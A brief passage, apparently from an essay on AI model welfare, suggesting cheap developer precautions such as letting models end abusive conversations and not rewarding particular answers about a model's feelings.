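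Developers can take precautions that cause little inconvenience without setting a wellbeing score that a model must reach. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, which inconveniences users little if the models feel nothing. Developers could also avoid rewarding particular answers about a model's feelings, and disclose any such training they do, so that models' reports about their feelings are worth studying later.
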